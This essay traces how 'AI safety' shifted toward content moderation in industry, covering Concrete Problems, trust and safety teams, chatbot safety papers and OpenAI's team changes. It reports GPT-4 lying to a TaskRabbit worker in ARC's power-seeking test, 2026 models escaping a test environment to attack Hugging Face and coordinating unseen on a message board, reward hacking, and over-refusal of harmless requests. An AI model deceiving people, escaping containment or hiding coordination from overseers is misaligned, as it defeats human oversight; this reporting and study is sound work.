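# How "AI safety" came to mean content moderation in industry, and what that did to the field

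## What "safety" meant before ChatGPT

"AI safety" refers to efforts to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. For most of the 2010s, the phrase was used mainly by a small group of researchers who feared a catastrophe from AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies also used "safety" for more everyday work, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes, filtering hate speech out of its answers, and closing fraudsters' accounts. The word entered team names and job titles, and came to cover people working on spam as well as those concerned with human extinction.

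*Catastrophic-risk safety* is work meant to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control and misuse that kills large numbers of people. *Content safety* is work meant to stop a model from producing harmful or offensive output, such as hate speech, sexual material or instructions for crime.

Internet companies had run "trust and safety" teams since around the turn of the century, and researchers who built chatbots were calling inoffensive replies "safe" years before ChatGPT. This history only partly fits the account journalists usually give, in which the meaning of "AI safety" shifted over time to content moderation. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (June 2024), for example, traces the phrase from researchers who worried a decade earlier about a hostile superhuman machine, to specialists in algorithmic bias, and then to the "guardrails" that companies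 added to chatbots in 2022.

### A label for accidents

The use of "safety" to refer to catastrophic risk draws on the idea of existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. David Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes how people worried about existential risk came to call their work "AI safety". Krueger is an AI researcher, a long-standing member of that community and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute. According to Krueger, the community adopted the label around 2015 to try to make the study of extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

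The effort partly worked, but it had a drawback. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, went by "AI safety researcher" but not by "AI *existential* safety researcher". By then, members of the community had begun to promote the longer phrase because the shorter one had become so broad. Krueger contributed through a 2020 paper with Andrew Critch that distinguishes "existential safety" from safety in general. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog essay from the same year, called the distinction welcome and overdue.

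So the story about legitimacy is the recollection of one participant who took a side in the argument over the name. The paper Krueger cites as an example partly supports it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, complained that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. It argued that the subject could be discussed productively without them and that invoking them invited imprecise speculation. This objection is about method, though the paper could also have served public relations.

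Their subject was the accident, which they defined as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The fault might lie in the objective itself, in the cost of checking behaviour against it, or in the learning process. From these sources they drew five research problems, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

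- Avoiding negative side effects: a robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase that stands in its way, since its objective puts no value on vases.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot rewarded for an office in which it sees no mess may switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from infrequent checks that it may bin a stray candy wrapper but not a stray phone.
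- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: methods that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot ought to notice that it is out of its depth.

The list lasted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still took it as a commonly cited taxonomy of the field.

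"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions offensive text from language models once, under distributional shift. A model might produce such text while being confident that it was fine, much as a diagnostic system might be confidently wrong about a patient. The paper places deliberate misuse outside its five problems, listing "abuse" near the end among neighbouring topics such as privacy, fairness and security. It also describes systems that only give recommendations to people as having "relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with systems that control things directly.

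Meanwhile, the term *alignment* was starting to replace "safety". It means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the existential-risk community coined the term for the hard technical core of its problem, how to build a system that one could safely trust with real power. Most AI researchers found that question silly until GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next word of internet text. It would complete a list of French fruit names if a user set the list up cleverly, but it did not follow instructions. Getting the model to use its abilities on request was a separate task, and alignment researchers already had a name for it. Mainstream researchers then used "alignment" loosely, for getting language models to do what people want. According to Krueger's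 doctoral thesis, by 2021, before ChatGPT was released, "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the popular name for technical work on existential risk.

### The people who police platforms

*Trust and safety* is the internet industry's name for the teams that write and enforce rules on abuse, fraud and harmful content. The auction site eBay gave the phrase its early prominence. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (Cryst, Grossman and colleagues) traces the phrase to a 1999 press release for eBay's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which gave users customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. In 2002 eBay hired a former federal prosecutor to run a team called "Rules, Trust and Safety", whose job was to spot fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among eBay's users and between them and the company,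 and "safety" meant keeping those users from harm.

From there the name spread across the industry. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, published by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), places its emergence between 1999 and 2010. Early teams dealt with scams, phishing, spam and malware. Social media then brought a volume of public posts that, in the words of TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, made dedicated moderation teams "a business imperative". A team now writes the company's content rules, builds the tools that detect violations, and decides what to do about the posts and accounts that those tools or other users report. According to TSPA, one motive for this work was that companies learned that unchecked abuse drives users away and damages reputation and profit.

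Trust and safety focuses on harm that people cause deliberately. Cryst and colleagues define the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, "often using products the way they are designed to work". Their example is a threat against someone's family, sent through a messaging app that delivers it as designed. In *Concrete Problems*, by contrast, a machine breaks a vase although nobody intended it to.

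AI safety and trust and safety also drew on different people. Amodei and colleagues were machine-learning researchers who looked for remedies in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), information theory and econometrics, and who hoped for experiments and general methods. The first issue of the trust and safety journal included work by a legal scholar, political scientists, psychologists and a computer scientist. Its priorities were child exploitation, suicide and self-harm, terrorism, harassment, fraud and disinformation. Much of the practical knowledge stayed inside companies, and little of it reached engineers in training. The textbook *Introduction to Trust and Safety* was written to make the subject a standard part of their education, which implies that it wasn't already.

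Alex Stamos, one of the journal's founders, teaches a Stanford course on trust and safety and has tried to explain to his students why people in AI misunderstand each other. In *AI Safety Part I*, Stamos (2026) defines AI safety as an umbrella term for all efforts to prevent AI from causing harm, but warns that four communities use the term differently.

| Community | What it works on | Time horizon | What it wants to know |
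|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Existential risk from human-level general AI | 4 to 25 years | Whether AI will kill everyone |
| Fairness | Bias and who answers for it | Systems already in use | Whether AI treats groups unequally |
| Trust and safety | Abuse on platforms and how to moderate it | The present | How people misuse AI |
| AI security | Attacks on AI systems | Day-to-day operations | How an attacker could break in |

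Stamos is not a neutral observer. On the same slide, he says that the trust and safety community has decades of experience with problems "that the AI safety field is just discovering". His division is still useful because it is based on who is asking and what they fear. But none of its four rows covers the researchers who built chatbots, whose use of "safety" comes closest to what a ChatGPT user would later encounter.

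### Offensive or safe

Microsoft's chatbot Tay became a cautionary tale for chatbot research in March 2016, three months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. Twitter users goaded it into posting inflammatory and racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after launch, according to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop, Toward User-Oriented Agents* (2020).

In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues took Tay as a sign of a general problem. Dialogue models imitate the conversations they learn from, so the team ran an automatic hate-speech detector over datasets that researchers commonly used. It flagged 2.38% of the entries in a set of Reddit political discussions and 0.63% in a set from Twitter. When sampled at random, two models that the team trained on the Twitter set produced hate speech at about the same rate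 as the set itself. The detector also wrongly marked talk of "killing" a computer process as hate speech in a collection of technical-support chats, and the team had to correct the results. Public chatbots would later make the same kind of error, known as *over-refusal*, by declining harmless requests because they resembled forbidden ones.

Within two years, "safe" had come to mean "not offensive" in this literature. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), by Emily Dinan and colleagues, treats its task as a two-way choice, "offensive or safe".

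The fullest early treatment was Facebook's *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). Xu, Ju and colleagues began with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot trained largely on Reddit. They paid crowdworkers to chat with several bots and provoke them into saying something unacceptable, which produced 5,784 conversations. They set aside 180 of these as a test, had each bot reply, and asked three people to judge every reply. Without protection, BlenderBot gave an acceptable reply 55% of the time.

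The main remedy was a *moderation classifier*, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs by type of harm so that a system can block them or send them for review. Xu and colleagues were already calling this a "classic" approach in 2020. Their classifier labeled messages from both the user and the bot as safe or unsafe. When it flagged a message, the bot either gave a stock apology or changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. The share of acceptable replies rose to 87.2% with an ordinary classifier and to 94.4% with one also trained on the crowdworkers' provocations. Other crowdworkers found the protected bots about as pleasant to talk to as the unprotected one. This mattered to the team, who pointed out that a bot can avoid giving any offense by answering every remark with "I don't know how to respond".

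They also tried to do without the separate classifier, partly because anyone who downloaded an open model could remove it. They found the offensive exchanges in the training conversations and replaced the replies with a change of subject. For example, the reply to a sneer about someone's looks became an offer to discuss paddleboarding. The model learned to deflect by itself. This is close to what the industry now calls a *refusal*, a trained response in which a model declines a request that breaks its developer's content policy. One small version changed the subject far too often.

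Nearly everything in the paper would have been familiar to a Facebook moderator, and some of its data came from website moderation. The classifiers were trained partly on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments that earlier researchers had labelled for personal attacks, and Xu and colleagues placed their work among studies of hate speech, cyberbullying and trolling.

### How Google scored LaMDA

Google's version followed in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. LaMDA was a family of conversational models, the largest with 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured the models on quality, factual grounding and safety, and explained that a model could do well on quality and still be unsafe for users.

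The team defined "unsafe" through rules that LaMDA should never break, which they derived from Google's published AI Principles. The rules fall into three groups. The first covers a wide range of risks of harm, from encouragement of self-harm and instructions for human trafficking to medical claims, investment advice, gratuitous swearing, and promotion of alcohol, gambling or fireworks. The second covers slurs, stereotypes and other unjust treatment of groups. The third covers misinformation and opinions "likely to incite strong disagreement", such as a position for or against a political candidate.

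Crowdworkers and Google employees held 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics, and some in which they tried to make it misbehave. Three other people then judged whether each of the model's replies violated each objective, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A reply scored 1 if at least two of them answered "no" on every objective, and 0 otherwise. A model's safety score is the percentage of its replies that scored 1. For the final test, the team used 1,458 turns that they had kept out of training, all from the conversations in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

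The largest LaMDA model scored 88 before any safety training and 95.2 when finished, which reduced the number of failed replies on this test from roughly 175 to roughly 70. Making the model larger did little by itself. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the score without safety training by about three points, from 84.8 to 88, while the finished 2-billion-parameter model scored 93.8. Most of the gain came from a filter. The network that wrote candidate replies also learned to predict how people would rate them, and the system discarded candidates whose predicted safety was too low before picking the best of the rest.

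One of the published conversations shows the result. A user asks for Ford's share price, gets it, and asks whether to buy. LaMDA suggests consulting a financial adviser. The user asks several more times, increasingly impatient, and LaMDA keeps apologizing and declining, as later commercial chatbots often would.

Thoppilan and colleagues admitted that the score was crude. A needless obscenity and a guide to violent assault each counted as one unsafe reply. The rules reflected American norms and did not cover loss of human control. The ratings could not detect harms that develop slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the bot. The paper listed manipulation of users and malicious use of the model as topics for future research.

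This usage extended beyond two American companies. *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a March 2022 survey that pays particular attention to Chinese dialogue systems, says a safe chatbot should avoid aggression and insults, not go along with a user's toxic remarks, and not leak private information.

### Drift or collision

The early documents on content safety start with Tay, disputes on Wikipedia and Google's corporate principles. Had content safety grown out of work on catastrophic risk, one would expect them to start with accidents or superintelligence. By January 2022 the whole system was in place, with a list of forbidden content, a trained filter, a polite refusal and a single number called "safety". Because the content sense of the word had a separate origin, much of what happened next looks less like a drift in meaning than a collision between two uses of the same word.

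The two communities were never completely separate. Their members worked in the same buildings and read some of the same papers. Henderson and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems*. Thoppilan and colleagues described their safety work, broadly, as "a process for AI value alignment", using the other community's term for a set of rules about swearing and share tips. Amodei and colleagues had thanked two of LaMDA's co-authors, Quoc Le and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, in 2016.

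There was also one real case of widening. If Krueger is right, the catastrophic-risk community deliberately broadened its own term, "AI safety", around 2015 to include crashing cars and clumsy robots, but it was not trying to include content moderation. Chatbot researchers mostly wrote of "safety" or "dialogue safety", so the full phrase "AI safety" may well have changed its meaning after 2022, even though the content sense of "safety" was already old. Scholars who speak here of *concept creep*, the gradual widening of a harm-related concept to milder or new kinds of case, are referring to the full phrase.

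Calling the change a drift would imply that people who once worked on catastrophic risks turned to milder ones, whereas calling it a collision would imply that different people arrived with their own training and their own idea of the job. When OpenAI set up a trust and safety team, it could recruit from an occupation that had been policing the internet for two decades.

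## OpenAI: from refusals to job titles

ChatGPT users encounter OpenAI's safety work mostly as refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes in detail how the company trains a model to refuse. It compares GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions with few safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public. One test prompt, written as a post on a gun-rights forum, asked which websites sell unlicensed guns. GPT-4-early named two and warned that some sellers might be scammers, thieves or undercover agents. GPT-4-launch apologized and advised following local gun laws.

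### How a policy becomes a refusal

The first step is to write rules for what the model may not produce, precise enough for a stranger to apply. OpenAI's published rules for sexual text have three classes: non-sexual text, erotic text, and text about acts that would generally be illegal in real life. Under these rules, elves and Bigfoot count as people and a unicorn counts as an animal. Staff had GPT-4 label a set of test passages and then looked at its mistakes, which could reveal gaps in the wording.

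Contractors then turn the rules into examples by writing sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI trains the model to imitate them. The contractors also rank several of the model's own answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI uses these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts how much a typical contractor would like a given answer. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The content policy gets into the model because OpenAI instructs the contractors to favor refusals for certain kinds of request.

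Those instructions always leave gaps, and OpenAI found that the model behaved erratically in them. It also found that GPT-4-early refused too often and hedged too much. To fix both problems, OpenAI used a "rule-based reward model", which was GPT-4 itself reading a rubric. It sorted each answer into a class, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe and helpful reply. OpenAI rewarded refusals on prompts it knew to be harmful and answers on prompts it knew to be harmless. It gave these scores enough weight to override the ordinary reward model where the contractors' preferences favored the wrong behavior.

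One published rubric has eighteen classes. The first is for a bare apology that starts with "I", gives no reasons, avoids the word "we", and doesn't mention safety, law or OpenAI's policies. So the company could specify and measure the curt tone that many users came to know.

Most of the training prompts came from real conversations, with the users' consent. OpenAI used human reviewers, GPT-4 and its Moderation API (a set of classifiers that outside developers can also use) to sort them by topic. To teach the model which requests to refuse, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical harmless ones, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse the harmless versions. It also collected rankings from people who were trying to trick the model into breaking the rules, which is known as jailbreaking. Training on these rankings helped, but jailbreaks still worked.

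The last layer sits outside the model. Classifiers scan what users type and what they get back, and OpenAI can warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly ask for forbidden content. Reviewers check that the classifiers flag the right things, and investigators study unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. Chatbot researchers already had classifiers and trained refusals, but account enforcement came from trust and safety.

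OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for disallowed content. This figure is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had complied with 40 of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have complied with about seven. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medicine and self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

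The first two of these numbers measure how well the model follows one company's rules, and OpenAI was fairly candid about the weaknesses of such rules. A classifier might allow a love story about a heterosexual couple but flag a similar one with queer characters. "I will kill you" is alarming from a children's chatbot but ordinary in a thriller. OpenAI's staff had designed and tested most of the measures in English, from an American point of view.

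The system card also covers risks beyond content. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 to test for "power-seeking". ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, gave it a little money, and tested whether it could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. During one task the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get them to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the models it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, but it could not fine-tune them and never had the final version. OpenAI also hired forecasters to estimate whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up the race between AI developers,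 and they predicted that delaying the release another six months would slow the race.

Both senses of safety therefore appeared in the same document, and the more than 50 outside experts who tested GPT-4 included alignment researchers as well as people from trust and safety. But the headline safety figures were all about content. The two senses also overlap, because OpenAI used the same refusal training against requests for hateful jokes (content safety) and for instructions to make dangerous chemicals (catastrophic-risk safety).

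### "Our approach to AI safety"

Three weeks after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a much shorter statement for the general public. It has six headings.

The first, on building safer systems, covers testing before release and calls for regulation. The second argues for learning from real use. OpenAI says gradual release lets it respond to how people actually misuse its systems, "not just theories about what misuse might look like". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made a similar complaint about speculation in 2016, but in defence of research on accidents, whereas OpenAI was defending the release of a product.

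The third heading, "Protecting children", includes the minimum age for users, a ban on hateful, harassing, violent and adult content, and the 82% figure. That figure covers disallowed requests of every kind, whoever made them. The same section describes the detection of known child abuse images, which OpenAI reports to the American clearing house for such material. The fourth heading is about removing personal information from training data, and the fifth is about factual accuracy, where OpenAI says GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

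OpenAI discusses systems more powerful than GPT-4 in a few sentences under the post's sixth heading, "Continued research and engagement". It promises to be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models, says it may sometimes need to wait longer than the six months it spent on GPT-4, and calls for effective governance "at a global scale, so no one cuts corners to get ahead". OpenAI does not say what might go wrong, and the post does not mention extinction, loss of control or weapons.

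*OpenAI plays hot potato in safety blog post*, from the newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week, reported that AI experts and political figures were asking whether OpenAI acknowledged an existential risk at all, and that journalists saw the post as a response to several controversies at once. OpenAI was under pressure over children, privacy and invented facts, which probably explains much of the post's focus on them, and its staff had covered weapons and self-replication in the system card a few weeks earlier. The post's title still matters, because a member of the public who looked up OpenAI's view of "AI safety" in April 2023 would have found mainly content rules and consumer protection.

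OpenAI later moved away from that emphasis. Its statement *How we think about safety and alignment* discusses safety in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and describes running increasingly powerful systems "with humans in control".

### From one moderator to three teams

OpenAI hired its first head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *The head of OpenAI's trust and safety group, Dave Willner, departs*. Willner had started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. According to Stanford's *Dave Willner* page, he then became one of Facebook's original moderators, was given the job of writing its first systematic content policies, and later spent several years building a community policy team at Airbnb. OpenAI gave the job to a specialist in content policy,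 as one would expect if two established meanings of "safety" had met, rather than one gradually changing into the other.

Willner left in July 2023, citing the strain on family life, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). That December, The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* reported that the company seemed to have quietly given up looking for a successor. The team had worked to stop OpenAI's products from generating disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) relayed the report that three groups, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, would replace the team.

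Safety Systems probably absorbed OpenAI's moderation work, while Preparedness and Superalignment had developed separately. Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, described both as existing teams in a talk on December 9, before these reports appeared. The dates therefore don't support reading the reports to mean that OpenAI split its moderators into three groups and assigned two of them to work on catastrophe.

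In that talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) explained the division by who harms whom. Safety Systems worried about "bad people exploiting our systems", while Superalignment, at the other end of the spectrum, worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness covered the rest, which Madry described as "bad people doing bad things with AI".

This is memorable, but the descriptions of Safety Systems and Preparedness are nearly the same. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write scam emails and someone who uses it to design a pathogen would fit either description. Journalists got a different explanation, based on time. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), Safety Systems dealt with current products, Superalignment with future systems that outstrip human abilities, and Preparedness with the stage in between, the most powerful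 models under development. The scale of the harm is what separates the scammer from the pathogen designer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and it explicitly includes existential risk.

The framework had the team grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. A model that could copy itself out of OpenAI's computers despite the security in place, for example, would be graded critical in the last area. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Ordinary content moderation, which usually penalizes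 posts or accounts, has no counterpart to these restrictions on the company's own product.

Four people, including Madry, were doing this work in December 2023. Axios reported that Madry expected the team to grow to 15 to 20 people, about the size of each of the other two teams.

Madry also told a United States Senate forum that month that work on catastrophic risk was "just one piece of our overall approach to safety and alignment", alongside work on bias, false statements and misuse (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023). By then OpenAI was deliberately using "safety" as an umbrella term. For a government summit on AI in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten safety practices. It begins with pre-release testing under the Preparedness Framework and also includes abuse monitoring, child protection, election integrity, research on weapons risk and oversight by the board.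 The list does not distinguish practices meant to prevent a scandal from those meant to prevent mass death.

### Closures and mergers

The Superalignment team, which OpenAI had promised a fifth of the company's computing power, lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

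The closure of Mission Alignment is weaker evidence of retreat than the closure of Superalignment, which had a research programme and a large promised budget. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment had seven employees and existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. In OpenAI's own description, though, quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, the team made sure that the company's systems were "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The team could have done some of both. TNW, a technology news site, calls it the successor to Superalignment, which would make its closure a second setback for the same research, but the other reports make that doubtful.

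A count of closed teams also leaves out the people who stayed. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a short report from the trial, lists the groups he named: safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research left over from Superalignment and AGI Readiness. If the 2023 figures are right, OpenAI's three safety teams had about 40 people in total that year. The counts of 40 and 200 may not cover the same kinds of job, and neither shows what share worked on catastrophic risk. Still, the number of people in jobs labeled "safety" almost certainly grew a good deal while the named teams were created and closed.

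In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety into research. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left the company. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. In his memo, as quoted by TNW, Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, since safety staff who work alongside the engineers may catch problems sooner but find it harder to insist on a delay.

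### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Also in July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the change to the team as streamlining. Other outlets repeated the story, including Engadget, where *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) tied the change to a wider restructuring.

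"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that TNW added on August 18 to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. As of that date, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

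Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle the separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The two sides disagree about whether a team still exists once its head has moved to other work and its subjects have been divided among different people.

Preparedness was already part of OpenAI's Safety Systems organization in December 2025, when the company advertised for a new head of the team (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The July change therefore removed a layer within Safety Systems, which is less drastic than abolishing an independent watchdog.

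It could still matter. TNW points out that under the old arrangement one named team judged whether a model had become too dangerous, and outsiders could hold that team to account. The case for the new arrangement is that a central risk team can end up issuing warnings that nobody acts on, and that specialists may do more good working next to the people who build the models. The evidence so far doesn't settle which of these happened at OpenAI, but even the *Financial Times* account describes the company's work on catastrophic risk as continuing.

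### A vacancy in "AI safety"

Job advertisements are a useful check on this, because a company has to describe the work it will pay for. OpenAI's undated advertisement for a *Software Engineer, AI Safety* offers between $207,000 and $385,000 a year plus equity. The engineer will help to "build out our trust and safety capabilities". The first listed duty is to build and maintain "anti-abuse and content moderation infrastructure", and another is to deal with live incidents on the platform. Suitable candidates will have worked on content safety, fraud or abuse, or will be excited about "present-day ('now-term') AI safety".

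Whoever wrote the advertisement seems to have known the older sense of "AI safety" and used "now-term" to warn people that this was a different job. A recruiter has no need to specify the kind of AI safety unless some applicants are likely to have another kind in mind.

The surviving version of the advertisement is probably from 2024 or later, because its legal notices cite a Los Angeles County ordinance on hiring people with criminal records that took effect that year. It also places the job in Safety Systems, a name that OpenAI was using by December 2023. The core of the text may be older. The paragraph on the role mentions working with "our entire engineering team" and building up trust and safety, which would have suited Willner's small group in 2022 or 2023. OpenAI may have added a new team description and updated legal text to an existing advertisement. If so, the page doesn't show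 whether "AI Safety" was in the title from the start or was added with the new team.

The December 2025 advertisement for a head of Preparedness makes a good comparison, since both jobs were in the same part of the company.

| | Software Engineer, AI Safety | Head of Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated, probably 2024 or later | December 2025 |
| Part of OpenAI | Safety Systems | Safety Systems |
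| Main duty | Build anti-abuse and moderation systems | Lead the Preparedness Framework |
| Harms in view | Abuse, fraud, "unwanted behavior" | Misuse, cyberattacks and other severe risks |
| Methods | Classifiers, monitoring, incident repair | Threat models, capability tests, risk thresholds |

OpenAI put "AI Safety" in the title of the moderation job and used another name for the job concerned with catastrophe. Two advertisements are limited evidence, and OpenAI has used the language of catastrophe elsewhere. The description of alignment work that TechCrunch quotes includes the aim that systems should "avoid catastrophic behavior". But the advertisements show how much the term's meaning had changed inside OpenAI. Someone who applied for the engineering job expecting "AI safety" in its 2015 sense would have ended up maintaining content moderation systems.

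OpenAI's April 2025 report to an international monitoring scheme, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), has the same mixture. OpenAI describes how it grades models under the Preparedness Framework and says that its safety systems teams also model "a variety of potential risks and harmful content".

### The pause of August 2026

The evidence is mixed on whether moderation gradually took over the name, staff and budget of work on catastrophic risk. The 2023 statement, the closed teams and the engineering job all fit that account, but other evidence doesn't.

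OpenAI's official list of catastrophic risks got narrower while its use of "safety" was broadening. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but it drops persuasion, which was the closest of the original four areas to disinformation and so to a moderator's work.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it meets either of two tests. The first is finding unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The second is planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In 2023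 the first test had required success "across all software projects", which is much harder to meet. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It would slow the model's development until suitable safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported.

Eleven days later, OpenAI went further and disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff gathered "more evidence of alignment". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,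 told reporters that AI companies and countries needed tools for coordinating such slowdowns. Unlike content moderation, these are steps that people in the catastrophic-risk community had been asking companies to take for years.

There are reasons not to make too much of the pause. The account comes mostly from OpenAI, which continued smaller training runs and product work. The pause also followed a serious failure. Forlini reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents had coordinated for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. Even so, a company whose safety work had shrunk to moderation would have had no threshold for Astra to reach, and would hardly have paused its largest training run over what a model might do by itself.

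The new monitoring system also resembles earlier "now-term" safety work. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff on the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The abuse pipeline in the GPT-4 system card followed the same basic steps of classification, escalation, human review and suspension, but it monitored customers rather than the model.

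On OpenAI's website, the word "safety" has stayed closer to its everyday sense. *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026 under the label "Safety", covers mass shootings, threats, and how ChatGPT should tell a worried question or a piece of fiction from a real plan for violence. OpenAI filed the August 7 announcement about Astra under "Security", and the one about the training pause under "Company".

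## Google and Anthropic: two ways to organise two kinds of safety

Google and Anthropic each run a popular chatbot and employ researchers who worry that a later model could cause a catastrophe. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops Gemini, and Anthropic develops Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so one might expect the older meaning of "AI safety" to have survived best at Anthropic.

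Google spreads its safety work over several divisions and keeps moving the teams around. Anthropic has put most of its work on misuse, from spam to biological weapons, into one department called Safeguards, and has a separate team for alignment research.

### Where Google's ethicists went

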